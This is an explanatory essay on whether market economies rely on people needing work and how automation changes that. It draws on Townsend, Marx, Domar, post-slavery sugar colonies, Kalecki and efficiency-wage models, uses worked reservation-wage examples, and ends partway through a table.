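# Does a market economy need people who have to work, and does automation change that?

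## What it means to need work, and what is being asked

In a market economy, private owners run most firms, hire people for wages and try to sell what those people make at a profit. Most adults live on their own wages or those of someone in their household. Some of this paid work consists of necessary jobs, meaning work that others depend on and few would do unpaid: cleaning hospitals, picking vegetables, collecting rubbish, washing and feeding people too frail to do it themselves. If nobody had to take a job to live, would anyone still do these jobs, and would the economy as a whole still run? Does the answer change once machines do the cleaning, picking and lifting?

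Critics of poor relief in the eighteenth century, Karl Marx in the nineteenth and many modern economists have all argued that capitalism works only while enough people need jobs. They disagree about most other things, including what it means to need a job. Some mean that people would go hungry without work, and others mean that there are more applicants than jobs.

### Need and slack

Pressure to work is whatever pushes people to take jobs and keep them. People also work for other reasons. A surgeon with ample savings may keep operating because she likes it or wants a boat, without any pressure to do so. The pressure has two sources, need and slack, and writers on the subject often switch between them without noticing.

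People need work when they have no adequate income without a job. The classic description is in Marx's *Capital Volume One*, where the wage worker is "free in the double sense". He owns his capacity to work and may sell it to whomever he likes, and he has nothing else to sell, with no land or tools of his own and no stock of food to live on while he makes something for the market. Marx added that this division between owners and workers came from history, not nature, so it makes sense to ask what would happen if a society changed it, for instance by sending everybody money.

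Slack is a shortage of jobs relative to the people seeking them, which makes a lost job hard to replace. A few people are always between jobs because finding a good match takes time, and that little unemployment isn't slack. The amount of slack depends on how long someone who lost her job today would have to look for another.

An economy can have much slack and little need, or the reverse. In a rich country with generous benefits and 10% unemployment, a dismissed worker may wait a year for another job, but benefits keep her housed and warm in the meantime. In a poor country with full employment and no benefits, a worker can leave any one employer and start with another within days, but he cannot stop working for employers altogether.

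Finland comes fairly close to the rich country in this picture. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, put Finnish unemployment at 10.5% in October 2026, against 6.2% for the EU as a whole (*Euro area unemployment at 6.6%*, 2026). Even in rich countries, though, "little need" is relative. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich, found that safety-net benefits that do not depend on past contributions are too low on their own to lift people out of poverty in any of the countries it compared. In the United States and Canada, a single person who has used up her unemployment insurance gets less than 20% of the median household income in social assistance and housing allowances. Many governments also attach a work requirement to support, meaning that a person must work, or prove that he or she is seeking work, to receive it. This support relieves hunger but leaves a good part of the pressure to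 work in place.

The poor country is harder to recognise in the statistics. According to the ILO's *Indicator 8.5.2*, the UN labour agency's note on how to read unemployment rates, people without unemployment insurance or a safety net "must avoid unemployment", so they take up some activity, however little it brings in. A low unemployment rate can therefore be a sign of need. It can also hide underused labour, because the ILO counts as employed anyone who did any work for pay or profit during a short period such as a week or a day. A man selling phone chargers at a road junction counts as employed, though he may be waiting for a place in a factory. Worldwide, the ILO projects unemployment of about 4.9% for 2026, yet nearly 300 million people with work earn less than $3 a day (UN News, 2026).

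### What a monthly payment does to a cleaner

How much pressure need and slack put on a person depends on her outside option, which is what she can live on or do if she refuses or loses a job. Her outside option also helps set her reservation wage, the lowest pay at which she will take a given job.

Suppose a firm offers Rosa, a cleaner, 80 hours of night work a month at $12 an hour. She gets $800 a month from a small pension and her sister, whether or not she takes the job. The work is tiring, and she will do it only if it at least doubles her monthly income. The job must therefore pay at least $800 a month, which makes her reservation wage $10 an hour, so she accepts. Now suppose the government starts sending her $200 a month, whether or not she works. Her income without the job is now $1,000, so her reservation wage rises to $12.50 and she turns down the offer of $12.

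The firm can pay the extra 50 cents, make the shifts less miserable, look for someone whose alternatives are worse than Rosa's, buy a machine, or leave the offices dirty. Much of the disagreement in this subject is about which of these options firms would choose.

Rosa's reservation wage depends on whether she keeps the payment when she works. Suppose the $200 were a benefit that stopped when she took the job. Refusing the job would still leave her with $1,000, so she would want a total of $2,000 to take it. She has $800 of her own, so the job would have to pay the other $1,200, or $15 an hour. A basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no means test or duty to work. Because people keep it when they work, it raises the reservation wage by less than a benefit of the same size that they lose when they find a job.

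The doubling rule is invented, but it reflects something most economists accept, which is that an extra dollar matters less to a person the more dollars she has. Someone to whom every dollar mattered equally would ask for the same wage with or without the unconditional payment. The rule also implies that the payment raises reservation wages more for unpleasant work. Suppose Rosa would shelve books in a library, for the same hours, in return for only a quarter more income. The $200 payment raises her reservation wage for that job from $2.50 to about $3.13, an increase of 63 cents an hour, compared with $2.50 an hour for cleaning. If real people are at all like Rosa, unconditional cash makes unpleasant jobs harder to fill well before it makes pleasant ones hard to fill.

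In economics, the income effect is the change in how much people work when they have more money but their hourly pay stays the same. Rosa went from 80 hours to none because the firm offered her all or nothing. Given the choice, she might have dropped only one shift. A pay rise doesn't isolate the income effect, because it makes workers richer, which encourages them to work less, but also raises the pay they lose for each hour off, which encourages them to work more. A payment they receive whether or not they work has only the first effect.

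### Where slack comes in

Rosa's sums leave out slack, because her alternative was simply to live on what she had. A worked example in CORE Econ's *The firm and its employees*, a chapter of a free online economics textbook, brings it in. Maria earns $12 an hour, and the effort costs her the equivalent of $2, so the job is worth $10 an hour to her. If she loses it, she expects to search for 44 weeks, during which benefits and help from her family, less the unpleasantness of being out of work, are worth $6 an hour. After that she expects a job worth $9. She plans three years ahead, or 156 weeks. Over that time her outside option is worth, on average, $8.15 an hour:

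(44 × 6 + 112 × 9) ÷ 156 = 8.15

That is her reservation wage after subtracting the cost of effort. For a job as tiring as her present one, the lowest pay she would accept is $10.15 an hour. Her present job is worth $1.85 an hour more to her than the outside option, so she stands to lose $10,080 over three years of 35-hour weeks if her employer dismisses her. About $1 of the $1.85 is there because her next job is likely to be worse, and the other 85 cents because of the long wait to find it.

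In general form, with *s* for the share of the planning period that a person expects to spend searching, *u* for what an hour out of work is worth to her and *v* for what an hour in another job is worth, the reservation wage is:

*r* = *s* × *u* + (1 − *s*) × *v*

Slack affects *r* through *s*, and need affects it through *u*. If Maria's search took ten weeks instead of 44, as in a labour market where employers are short of people, *r* would rise from $8.15 to $8.81. If the search still took 44 weeks but her income out of work were $2 an hour higher, *r* would rise to $8.72. With these numbers, less slack and less need improve her bargaining position by nearly the same amount.

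The effects of need and slack also depend on each other. The extra $2 an hour adds 56 cents to Maria's reservation wage when she expects to search for 44 weeks, but only 13 cents when she expects to search for ten. If an hour out of work were worth as much to her as an hour in another job, the length of the search would not affect her reservation wage. A slack labor market therefore frightens people roughly in proportion to how much they need work. That is a reason to be careful with arguments that treat unemployment and poverty as either interchangeable or unrelated threats.

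### Four claims that sound like one

People who say a market economy needs people who have to work may be making any of four claims, and many make several at once.

One claim is that necessary jobs get filled because people need the work. Without that need, too few people would clean, lift, pick and collect, at least at any wage the rest of society would be willing to pay. The wage condition matters because Rosa's objection was to cleaning for $12, not to cleaning itself.

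Another claim is that slack in the labor market keeps workers putting in effort. An employer can buy Rosa's hours but cannot easily see how well she scrubs behind the radiators at three in the morning. On this view, she needs less supervision if she would struggle to find another job, because she takes care not to lose the one she has. Some firms add to the effect by paying more than the going rate, which economists call an efficiency wage.

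According to the argument about profit, need and slack together hold reservation wages down, which leaves owners enough profit to make them want to invest. The relevant measure is the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings, land and software. If an economy produces $100 and workers receive $60, the labour share is 60%. Wages and the labour share can move in opposite directions. If new machines double production to $200 and workers now receive $80, they are a third richer, but the labour share has fallen to 40%. So "wages low enough for profit" means low relative to what workers produce, and workers can still live well on them.

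The last claim, the earnings claim, is about people's spending and their view of the economic system. Firms need customers, and most customers are wage earners. Governments and owners need the public to tolerate private property and profit, and people may do so largely because they make a living under those arrangements. This claim is in tension with the claim about profit, because the wages one firm would like to cut are money that other firms' customers spend.

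A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the rest. Someone may think that necessary jobs would still be filled at $25 an hour if nobody needed to work, and fear for profits because of that wage. Someone else may think that nobody would collect rubbish unless they needed the money, but that fear of dismissal doesn't improve the quality of work, because people take pride in what they do or resent being watched. The claims also need different evidence. A trial that gave a thousand people a basic income could show whether they worked less, but it could show almost nothing about who would buy a country's goods if most of its wages disappeared.

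### Where automation comes in

Automation affects each claim differently. It weakens the staffing claim if machines take over the necessary jobs. But if software replaces bookkeepers and translators before any machine can safely bathe an old man, the necessary jobs still need people, and more people are looking for work. On effort, a robot scrubs floors without the threat of dismissal, and cameras that show a manager who is working make the threat less important for the remaining workers. But automation that puts many people out of work also strengthens the threat, because more people compete for jobs. On profit, a firm won't pay a person more than a machine would cost for the same task, and an owner whose machines do everything has no reason to care about anyone's reservation wage. Automation makes the earnings claim more pressing, because people whose work nobody needs have no wages to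 spend, and perhaps little to bargain with.

A large supply of workers who need jobs could either speed up automation or slow it down. Suppose a cleaning machine could do Rosa's work for the equivalent of $14 an hour. While she accepts $12, the firm has no reason to buy it. If she holds out for $12.50, the firm probably pays her. If she holds out for $15, it buys the machine. Workers' need for jobs may therefore delay the machines that would make that need unnecessary. But cheap labour also leaves firms with more profit, which they can spend on machines.

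Most of the debate falls into five views. The oldest is that necessary jobs get done only because some people need the money, so an adequate income without work would leave those jobs undone. The second, which runs from Marx to modern theories of efficiency wages, is that employers rely on unemployment to keep workers diligent and profits up, so lasting full employment would be a problem for them. The third is mainly about how the need to work affects automation, and holds that firms automate when labour is scarce and expensive, so a large supply of people desperate for work slows automation. The fourth, held by many advocates of a basic income for an automated economy, is that once machines do the necessary jobs, nobody has to be pushed into them and the pressure to work can end. The fifth and most pessimistic is that profits and public support both depend on workers being needed, so automation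 may remove both the pressure to work and the reasons anyone had to share the proceeds.

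## The view that necessary jobs are done only by people who need the money

In eighteenth-century England each parish taxed its landholders to support its poor, and by the 1780s the tax was rising fast. Joseph Townsend, a clergyman who had seen real misery on his rounds, argued in his 1786 pamphlet *A Dissertation on the Poor Laws* that the country would be better off repealing the law. He objected partly to the expense, reporting districts where the tax took more than half the rental value of the land. He also thought that a country which guaranteed food to everyone would run out of people for its worst jobs. It seemed to him a law of nature that the poor should be somewhat improvident, because otherwise nobody would take on "the most servile, the most sordid, and the most ignoble offices". He asked who but the poor and distressed would go to sea or into battle.

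Townsend also compared hunger with legal compulsion. English law did order the able-bodied poor to work, but he thought this involved "too much trouble, violence, and noise" and never produced good service, whereas hunger was a "peaceable, silent, unremitted pressure". His argument rests almost entirely on need and hardly at all on slack in the labour market, because he believed that a good servant dismissed by one master would soon find another. Parliament acted on similar reasoning in the Poor Law of 1834.

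Bernard Mandeville, a Dutch-born physician in London, had made a related case in 1723 against charity schools, which taught poor children to read and tried to make them virtuous. He wrote in *The Fable of the Bees* that in a free country without slaves, "the surest Wealth consists in a Multitude of laborious Poor". In his view, a boy who can read and write may become a clerk, and will then want much more money to muck out a stable. In the formula for the reservation wage, Townsend wanted to keep down *u*, the value of an hour out of work, and Mandeville wanted to keep down *v*, the value of an hour in another job.

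Townsend argued that raising wages made the poor work less, because they spent the surplus at the alehouse and lost two working days for every day they spent drunk. In modern terms, he thought the income effect of a pay rise outweighed the incentive of earning more per hour. Perhaps it did for some people. But if stable hands' pay rises and nobody else's does, some porters and gardeners will become stable hands, and the stables will get mucked out even if each man works a shorter week. Townsend also observed that Europeans had once lived without tea, sugar, tobacco or linen, and that wanting these things had made them work harder. That is hard to reconcile with his claim that, in general, only hunger moves the poor to labour.

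### Settlers without servants

Employers in colonies with empty land, or land that settlers treated as empty, saw what happened when workers could feed themselves. The most famous story comes from *England and America* (1833) by Edward Gibbon Wakefield, an English promoter of colonisation. Thomas Peel, he wrote, took £50,000 worth of provisions and equipment and a large party of working people to Swan River in Western Australia. Land there was so easy to get that the workers left him to farm for themselves, and Peel had nobody to make his bed or fetch him water from the river.

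As a remedy, Wakefield proposed that governments put a "sufficient price" on colonial land, high enough that a newcomer would have to work for wages for some years before he could buy any. The proceeds would pay for the passage of workers to replace him.

Marx devoted the last chapter of *Capital Volume One* to Wakefield's proposal. He accepted Wakefield's account of what had happened, and thought Wakefield had admitted in the colonies what economists at home denied. In Marx's view, a man with money and machinery can be a capitalist only if there are people who have nothing but wages to live on, and where there are no such people, the state has to create them.

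In *The Causes of Slavery* (1969), the MIT economist Evsey Domar developed the idea into a general argument, crediting Wakefield and Adam Smith among others. Suppose good land is available to anyone, and a family farming its own plot grows 100 sacks of grain a year (an invented figure). To hire that family, a landowner must offer at least 100 sacks, or they will farm for themselves. But they also grow 100 sacks on his land, so he has nothing left over. He can live well only by working himself, or by owning something scarce such as better land or expensive tools.

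If the government gives all the land to a few owners, that alone doesn't help them much, because workers are still scarce and can still move. The owners bid against each other until pay is close to 100 sacks again. They can live off their estates only if the government forbids the workers to leave. Domar concluded that of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work, "any two elements but never all three can exist simultaneously".

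His main case was Russia. The Moscow state paid its soldiers in land, but the peasants who were supposed to work that land moved to newly conquered territory along the Volga. Russian peasants were free before 1550 and had become serfs a hundred years later.

Domar's argument also works in reverse. As population grows and land becomes scarce, each extra worker adds less to the harvest, until hiring a free worker costs little more than feeding a slave. Owning workers then becomes pointless, and they become free, Domar wrote, "provided they stay poor". Townsend preferred hunger to legal compulsion as a way to make people work, and Domar's argument explains when a landowner would agree.

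Domar acknowledged that his theory did not account for politics. Free land makes forced labour attractive to landowners, but the government decides whether they get it. Labour became scarce in England after the Black Death of 1348, yet serfdom did not return, and he had no economic explanation that fitted the facts. VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion*, an article about serfdom in Bohemia, cites historians who argued that the plague helped to end serfdom because peasants could now move to vacant farms or to workshops in the towns. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011) reaches a similar result with a theoretical model. In the model, employers gain most from coercing workers who put in a lot of effort. Workers with better outside options put in less, so employers coerce them less. Scarce labour therefore gives employers more reason to want force, but it also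 makes it easier for workers to escape.

Domar's puzzle is also about who gets the grain. With free land and free peasants, families still grow grain, but they grow it for themselves, as they did in the American North, and there is no landlord.

### Sugar after slavery

Britain abolished slavery in its sugar colonies in 1834 and ended the forced "apprenticeship" that followed it in 1838. Planters then had to hire the people they had once owned. They needed the cane processed quickly because its juice ferments within twenty minutes of pressing, according to CaribbeanGenWeb (2014), a genealogy site that carries an old history of West Indian slavery. At harvest, planters expected about 90 hours of work a week. Henry Taylor, a British official who favoured abolition, did not believe that freed people would stay on the plantations for "any wages which the planter could afford to pay".

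The colonies differed enormously in how much land there was to go to. Engerman (2012), in *Institutional change*, set land per head beside the change in average yearly sugar output from 1824–33 to 1839–46. Ten of his fourteen colonies, from the most crowded to the emptiest:

| Colony | Square miles per 1,000 people | Change in sugar output | Earlier output regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barbados | 1.7 | +5.5% | no fall |
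| St Kitts | 2.9 | +3.8% | no fall |
| Antigua | 3.1 | +8.7% | no fall |
| Montserrat | 4.6 | −43.7% | 1867–76 |
| Nevis | 5.0 | −43.1% | 1867–76 |
| Grenada | 6.3 | −55.9% | never |
| Mauritius | 8.0 | +54.3% | no fall |
| Jamaica | 12.2 | −51.2% | 1930s |
| Trinidad | 47.7 | +21.7% | no fall |
| British Guiana | 832.4 | −43.0% | 1857–66 |

The three most crowded colonies maintained their sugar output, while Jamaica lost half of its output for about a century, as Wakefield would have expected. Montserrat and Nevis fit this pattern a little less well, since they were not much less crowded than Antigua but lost over 40%. Mauritius and Trinidad fit it even less well, because they had spare land and their output grew.

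Mauritius, in the Indian Ocean, brought in about 452,000 people from India to work on fixed-term contracts between 1834 and 1910. Most of Trinidad's land was empty, but the Crown owned 83% of the island and kept it off the market. Land mattered to a freed worker only if he could use it, and the law had a lot to do with whether he could. Like Mauritius, Trinidad later imported Indian workers on a large scale, about 145,000 by the count in Country Studies' *Caribbean Islands*, compared with 21,500 for Jamaica.

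At first, wages were higher where land was more plentiful. Thierens (2009), in a Guyanese newspaper history, reports that workers in British Guiana and Trinidad earned from one shilling and sixpence to two shillings and a penny a task, and that a strong worker could sometimes finish three tasks in a day. In Barbados, Antigua and St Kitts people earned a shilling a day or less. *Antigua and the Antiguans*, an 1840s book, puts the average on Antigua at eightpence a day, with a cottage, a vegetable plot and medical care. The Atlantic Monthly in March 1862 described an island with 800 people to the square mile, evidently Barbados, where anyone who rented a house on an estate had to work there a certain number of days for a sixth to a third less than the market wage.

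*Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages* (Dippel, Greif and Trefler, 2015) complicates the evidence so far for the view that need fills jobs. It uses data on wages, jail rates and exports for 14 colonies from 1838 to 1913. In many colonies, half or more of the freed people left the plantations within months of emancipation, and wages rose sharply. By 1848 wages had fallen back to their level before emancipation, because the planters had learned to use the legislatures, courts and police that they still controlled. They evicted workers who left in mid-season and destroyed those workers' crops. Magistrates jailed people for setting foot on abandoned estates. Colonial governments sold public land only in large lots or at inflated prices, which is close to what Wakefield had recommended.

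Over the following decades the world price of sugar fell by three-quarters, which should have pushed wages down. Wages did fall by 24% where sugar stayed dominant, but where it collapsed they rose by 20% and jail rates fell by 53%. Dippel and colleagues attribute the rise to the planters' loss of power. To check the direction of cause, they used hurricanes and the soil's suitability for cane, neither of which planters controlled. According to VoxEU's *Labour coercion and outside options*, a summary of the same research, coercion accounts for about three-quarters of the plantations' effect on wages. Jail rates are a rough measure of coercion, since they miss evictions and the land sales that never happened. Still, the evidence suggests that deliberate policy created much of the need for money in these colonies.

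In Jamaica, people who could refuse plantation work kept working, but for themselves, on food crops, coffee and livestock. The number of small freehold farms rose from 2,114 in 1838 to 19,397 in 1845 and about 50,000 in 1860, and the share of exports that came from freeholders and squatters rose from 10.4% in 1850 to 39.0% in 1890. Sugar exports shrank, and because buyers in London could get sugar elsewhere, Jamaican planters could not pass higher wages on to them. This makes sugar an unusually hard case for the view that employers can simply pay more. It also makes sugar a poor guide to jobs like cleaning wards, because a hospital can't import cleaning.

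Australian sugar growers had relied on contract workers from the Pacific islands, because white Australians would not work on plantations. When the government ended that traffic as part of its racist "White Australia" policy, it kept the sugar industry going by subsidising small farms worked by white farmers and taxing foreign sugar. Engerman notes that Australians expected this to make their sugar more expensive and were willing to pay. White Australians grew the crop once they had their own farms and were paid enough.

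### The argument, step by step

Put as carefully as its holders would allow, the argument is this:

1. Some jobs that other people depend on are so unpleasant that few would do them unpaid.
2. People with an adequate income from elsewhere would refuse these jobs at today's pay.
3. No rise in pay or improvement in conditions that the rest of society could afford would change enough minds.
4. There is no other acceptable way to get the work done.
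5. So if nobody needed the money, some necessary work would go undone.

Some necessary jobs are unpleasant, but fewer than it seems. People also do a great deal of hard and dirty work without pay for their own children or parents, or on their own land.

Many people with a basic income would refuse such jobs at today's pay, if they are anything like Rosa, who turned down $12 an hour once she had an extra $200 a month. The exodus from the plantations in 1838 is dramatic but imperfect evidence of the same thing, because those workers were leaving men who had owned them, and a cleaner with a basic income may have much less against her employer. Some people would still keep an unpleasant job for the extra money, since an adequate income is not a large one.

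Whether this view is right depends on pay. Adam Smith argued in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), ten years before Townsend's pamphlet, that where people can choose freely among occupations, unpleasant work pays more to make up for its hardship, dirt or disgrace. A collier in Newcastle earned about twice as much as a common labourer, and the public executioner earned more for the amount of work he did than any ordinary tradesman.

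John Stuart Mill objected in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) that the most exhausting and repulsive jobs are usually "paid the worst of all, because performed by those who have no choice". He thought Smith's logic held only if workers could refuse such jobs, and that if labour were scarce, disliked work would pay more than ordinary wages. Cleaners, for example, may earn little only because they have few alternatives, in which case their current wage is poor evidence of what they would have to be paid if they had more.

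The Belgian philosopher Philippe van Parijs built a case for basic income partly on this point. In *Real Freedom for All* (1995) he argued that an unconditional income lets people turn down lousy jobs, so employers must pay more for them or make them better. It also lets people accept interesting jobs that pay badly, so pay for those may fall. Karl Widerquist, in *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income* (2013), treats the power to say no as a condition of freedom. If people need a wage to eat, their agreeing to clean toilets is little evidence that the terms are fair. On that view, a shortage of cleaners in a society with a basic income is a sign that others are offering too little for the work, which they could also do themselves.

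The remaining premise, that nothing else would get the work done, is weak as a general rule. Firms may buy machines when labour is expensive. They may also bring in workers from poorer countries, as the planters did, though the jobs then still depend on the need of people from elsewhere. A society could also share the work out by rota or by lot. Townsend thought it absurd that the virtuous should draw lots to do the vilest jobs for the idle, but many countries have since drafted soldiers by lot, and soldiering was one of his own examples of work that people do only out of need.

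### A hundred cleaners

Suppose a town has 100 cleaners, each working 80 hours a month. Like Rosa, each will take the job only if it at least doubles her monthly income. Their other incomes differ, so the lowest hourly wage each will accept rises in steps of 4 cents, from $8.04 for the first cleaner to $12 for the hundredth. Employers cannot tell who would accept less, so they pay everyone $12 an hour, and the monthly wage bill is $96,000.

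Of the hundred cleaners, thirty clean hospital wards, and the hospital would pay almost anything to avoid leaving a ward dirty. Fifty clean the open floors of warehouses and supermarkets, a job a machine could do for the equivalent of $18 an hour. The last twenty clean small offices, whose tenants will pay up to $15 an hour and would sweep up themselves if it cost more.

A basic income of $200 a month raises every reservation wage by $2.50 an hour, as it did Rosa's. To keep all hundred cleaners, the town must now pay $14.50 an hour. That is below both $15 and $18, so nobody drops out and all the cleaning still gets done, including in the hospitals. Employers complain because the wage bill rises by about a fifth, to $116,000.

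A basic income of $800 a month raises every reservation wage by $10 an hour, and the three kinds of employer respond differently. The small offices sweep their own floors. The warehouses buy machines, since even the cheapest cleaner now wants $18.04 an hour. The hospital needs only thirty cleaners and can hire them at $19.20 an hour, which raises its monthly bill from $28,800 to $46,080. The other seventy cleaners each have $160 a month less than before and 80 more free hours.

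The ward cleaning, the one job in town that other people truly depend on, has all been done. Pay rises until someone takes the work or customers decide to do without it, and customers are slowest to give up what they need most. When an employer says that nobody wants to work any more, he usually means that nobody wants to work for $12. That is a real problem for him, and he may go out of business if his customers can buy elsewhere, but it is a different problem from having a job that no one will do at any wage the community could pay.

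The result depends heavily on the doubling rule. If the cleaners started from the same reservation wages but wanted only one and a half times their other income, the $800 would raise their reservation wages by $5. Eighty of the hundred would still work, at $16.20 an hour, and only the small offices would do their own sweeping.

The outcome also depends on who pays for the basic income. If the money comes from a new 40% tax on wages, the hospital must offer $32 an hour for its cleaners to take home $19.20. Its wage bill is then $76,800, more than two and a half times the original, though $30,720 of that goes back to the government in tax. The hospital raises its charges or asks for a bigger grant, and so do the care homes and the refuse service. Prices rise and the $800 buys less. Either people's reservation wages fall back, or the government raises the payment to keep up, which requires a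 higher tax, so fewer people work and there is less income to tax. Van Parijs accepts this limit. He argued for the highest basic income that a society can sustain, which may be less than a person needs to live on.

How soon a society reaches that limit depends on how much of its work is both necessary and unpleasant. If such jobs account for a fifth of all wages and a basic income doubles their pay, other workers would lose a quarter of their earnings by covering the whole cost, a large but possible loss. If such jobs account for half of all wages, doubling their pay would take everything the other workers earn. In Townsend's England, farming alone employed about a third of all workers, and there were also servants, carters, laundresses and sailors. He may have been closer to right about his own country than he would be about a rich one today.

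## The view that unemployment keeps workers disciplined and profits up

Townsend thought hunger was enough to make people work. Marx thought employers also needed some unemployment, because if firms compete for workers, wages will rise however badly people need jobs. In *The General Law of Capitalist Accumulation*, chapter 25 of *Capital Volume One*, he tried to explain why unemployment never disappears for long. Machines are a large part of his explanation.

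### The reserve army

Marx first leaves machines out of his argument. Owners reinvest part of their profits, so firms want more workers each year, and eventually there aren't enough. Wages then rise. If profits are still good, owners keep investing and wages keep rising. If higher wages cut profits enough to discourage owners, they invest less, firms stop competing for workers, and wages fall back. Without anyone planning it, this keeps wages from rising far enough to endanger profit.

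Marx then adds machines to his argument. As firms grow, they spend a larger share of their capital on equipment and materials and a smaller share on wages. In his example, capital triples from £6,000 to £18,000, but the share spent on wages falls from a half to a fifth, so the wage bill rises only from £3,000 to £3,600. Firms also replace worn-out equipment with better equipment that needs fewer workers. The workers they no longer need join what Marx called the industrial reserve army, which includes the unemployed, farm labourers ready to leave for the towns, and people scraping by on irregular piecework at home.

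Marx's best example is English farming between 1849 and 1859. War, railways, factories and mines drew labourers away, and weekly wages rose from seven shillings to eight in Wiltshire and from seven or eight to nine in Dorset. The farmers complained and bought machinery, and soon there were more labourers than they needed.

The reserve army of the unemployed lets employers expand suddenly, since a railway boom needs thousands of men at once and a new generation takes sixteen years or more to grow up. Marx quoted Herman Merivale, an Oxford economist, who warned that if surplus workers emigrated in a slump, manufacturers would be short of hands when trade revived. The reserve army also makes people with jobs accept longer hours and harder work for fear of losing their places. A firm that gets more work out of each person needs fewer people, which makes the reserve army bigger.

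Marx argued that privately owned machines are one of the main sources of the pressure to work, because they keep creating the surplus of workers that holds wages down.

In Marx's own example, the wage bill grows by a fifth, which means a fifth more jobs if wages don't change. Unless the working population grew by more than that in the same period, workers became scarcer. Marx believed that firms would shed workers faster than growth rehired them, and to an increasing extent, but the arithmetic doesn't guarantee it. The ILO's figure of about 4.9% for world unemployment is hard to reconcile with a pool of spare workers that always grows, even though Marx would also have counted people with irregular work. The more modest claim that slumps and new machines repeatedly refill the pool is more believable.

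### Why would employers oppose a boom?

By the 1940s most economists thought a government could end mass unemployment by borrowing and spending, which made unemployment partly a political choice. Michał Kalecki, a Polish economist then working in Oxford, wondered why business leaders resisted such spending. In the 1930s big business had opposed it in the United States, in France, and in Germany before Hitler, even though more jobs meant more customers and the borrowing required no new tax on profits.

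Kalecki, in *Political Aspects of Full Employment* (1943), thought that business leaders who opposed government spending to create jobs were protecting their influence over governments. While jobs depend on private investment, ministers have to avoid anything that might frighten investors, because lost confidence brings a slump. Once a government can create jobs with its own purchases, it has less reason to listen to them.

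Business leaders also disliked what the money would be spent on. Schools and roads did not compete with them, but a government that ran short of roads to build might nationalise the railways. They fought subsidies for ordinary people's consumption, such as family allowances or cheaper food, even harder, although these involve no state enterprise. Kalecki put this down to a moral principle, "You shall earn your bread in sweat", from which people with private means were exempt. There may also be a practical reason, which he did not give. Road building and family allowances both create jobs, but allowances also give people income without work, so they need those jobs less.

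Kalecki's best-known point is that "the sack" would stop working as a threat if full employment lasted. Workers would grow more confident, strikes would increase, and the boss would lose standing. He still expected profits to be higher on average under full employment than in an economy left to itself, and he expected firms to pass on most wage rises in higher prices, at the expense of people living on interest. He thought business leaders valued discipline in the factories and political stability more than the extra profit.

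Kalecki's account is quite different from Marx's, though people often cite the two together. In Marx's, unemployment protects profits, whereas in Kalecki's, employers give up some profit to maintain unemployment because it gives them authority. Which is closer to the truth depends on what happens to effort, wages and profits when jobs are plentiful.

Kalecki predicted a "political business cycle". In his account, the government borrows and spends in a slump because voters demand it and even business leaders accept that something must be done. As the boom approaches full employment, employers complain of indiscipline and lenders complain of rising prices. They press the government to cut its deficit, with support from economists who call the situation unsound. The cut causes another slump, and the spending starts again. His example was the United States, where the government sharply reduced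 its deficit in 1937, the boom broke down, and the government resumed spending in 1938.

Kalecki thought fascist governments had escaped this cycle. Nazi Germany reached full employment through rearmament, and its business leaders did not object, because the regime had suppressed the trade unions and built concentration camps. Political pressure had replaced unemployment as the means of disciplining workers. Similarly, the landowners Domar described wanted serfdom when free workers could easily leave.

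Sawyer (2023), in *Political Aspects of Full Employment*, written for the eightieth anniversary of Kalecki's article, found considerable support for Kalecki in later history. He cites the economist Alessandro Vercelli, who observed that big business backed the European spending cuts of the early 2010s although they hurt its balance sheets. He also cites Amit Bhaduri and Josef Steindl, who thought that banks and financiers had pushed hardest for tight budgets and high interest rates. But lenders who fear inflation and owners who fear that deficits will raise their taxes would lobby the same way even if they never considered factory discipline. Kalecki's prediction of the lobbying has held up rather well, but his explanation of it is much harder to check.

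### How much unemployment does it take?

Kalecki also left open why, if workers no longer fear being fired, managers don't just pay them more so that they have something to lose. In *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (1984), Shapiro and Stiglitz argued that managers do pay more, and that unemployment results because they all do it at once.

This view starts from the premise that employers cannot easily see how hard people work. Akerlof and Katz (1986), in *Do Deferred Wages Dominate Involuntary Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device?*, retell a story about dockers at St John's in Newfoundland. The men dropped two crates from a consignment of a hundred suits and pretended it was an accident. A forklift driver then stacked other cargo to hide them from the superintendent, leaving a space where they could try on the suits. The men took thirteen suits home under their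 clothes.

Shirking in the model is duller than this. A worker earns *w* an hour, and making an effort costs her the equivalent of *e* an hour. If she shirks she saves *e*, but the firm catches shirkers at a rate of *q* a year and dismisses them. Jobs also end for innocent reasons at a rate of *b* a year. Out of work, she gets a benefit of *w̄* an hour and finds a new job at a rate of *a* a year. She discounts the future at a rate of *r*, and *u* is the unemployment rate. (In Maria's sum, *u* and *r* stood for other things.)

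Let *J* be the value to her of having the job and making an effort, *S* the value of having it and shirking, and *O* the value of being out of work. Each value, multiplied by the discount rate, must equal what she gets now, plus or minus what she can expect to gain or lose when her situation changes:

- *r* × *J* = *w* − *e* − *b* × (*J* − *O*)
- *r* × *S* = *w* − (*b* + *q*) × (*S* − *O*)
- *r* × *O* = *w̄* + *a* × (*J* − *O*)

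She makes an effort if *J* is at least as large as *S*. When the two are equal, subtracting the second line from the first gives *q* × (*J* − *O*) = *e*, so the job must be worth at least *e* ÷ *q* more to her than being out of work. If effort costs her $4 an hour and the firm takes a year on average to catch a shirker, a full-time worker on 2,000 hours a year must stand to lose at least $8,000 if she is fired.

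The firm has no reason to pay more than it must, so *J* − *O* is exactly *e* ÷ *q*. Putting that into the first and third lines and subtracting one from the other gives:

*w* = *w̄* + *e* + (*e* ÷ *q*) × (*a* + *b* + *r*)

One more step brings in unemployment. If the unemployment rate is steady, as many people find jobs as lose them, so *a* × *u* = *b* × (1 − *u*), which means that *a* + *b* = *b* ÷ *u*. The lowest wage at which people make an effort is therefore:

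*w* ≥ *w̄* + *e* + (*e* ÷ *q*) × (*b* ÷ *u* + *r*)

Shapiro and Stiglitz called this the no-shirking condition. Suppose that effort costs $4 an hour, that 15% of jobs end each year and that the discount rate is 5%. The wage must then exceed the benefit by these amounts:

| Unemployment | Average time to find a job | If a shirker lasts a year (*q* = 1) | If a shirker lasts three months (*q* = 4) |
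|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7 weeks | $34.20 | $11.55 |
| 5% | 18 weeks | $16.20 | $7.05 |
| 10% | 39 weeks | $10.20 | $5.55 |
| 25% | 116 weeks | $6.60 | $4.65 |

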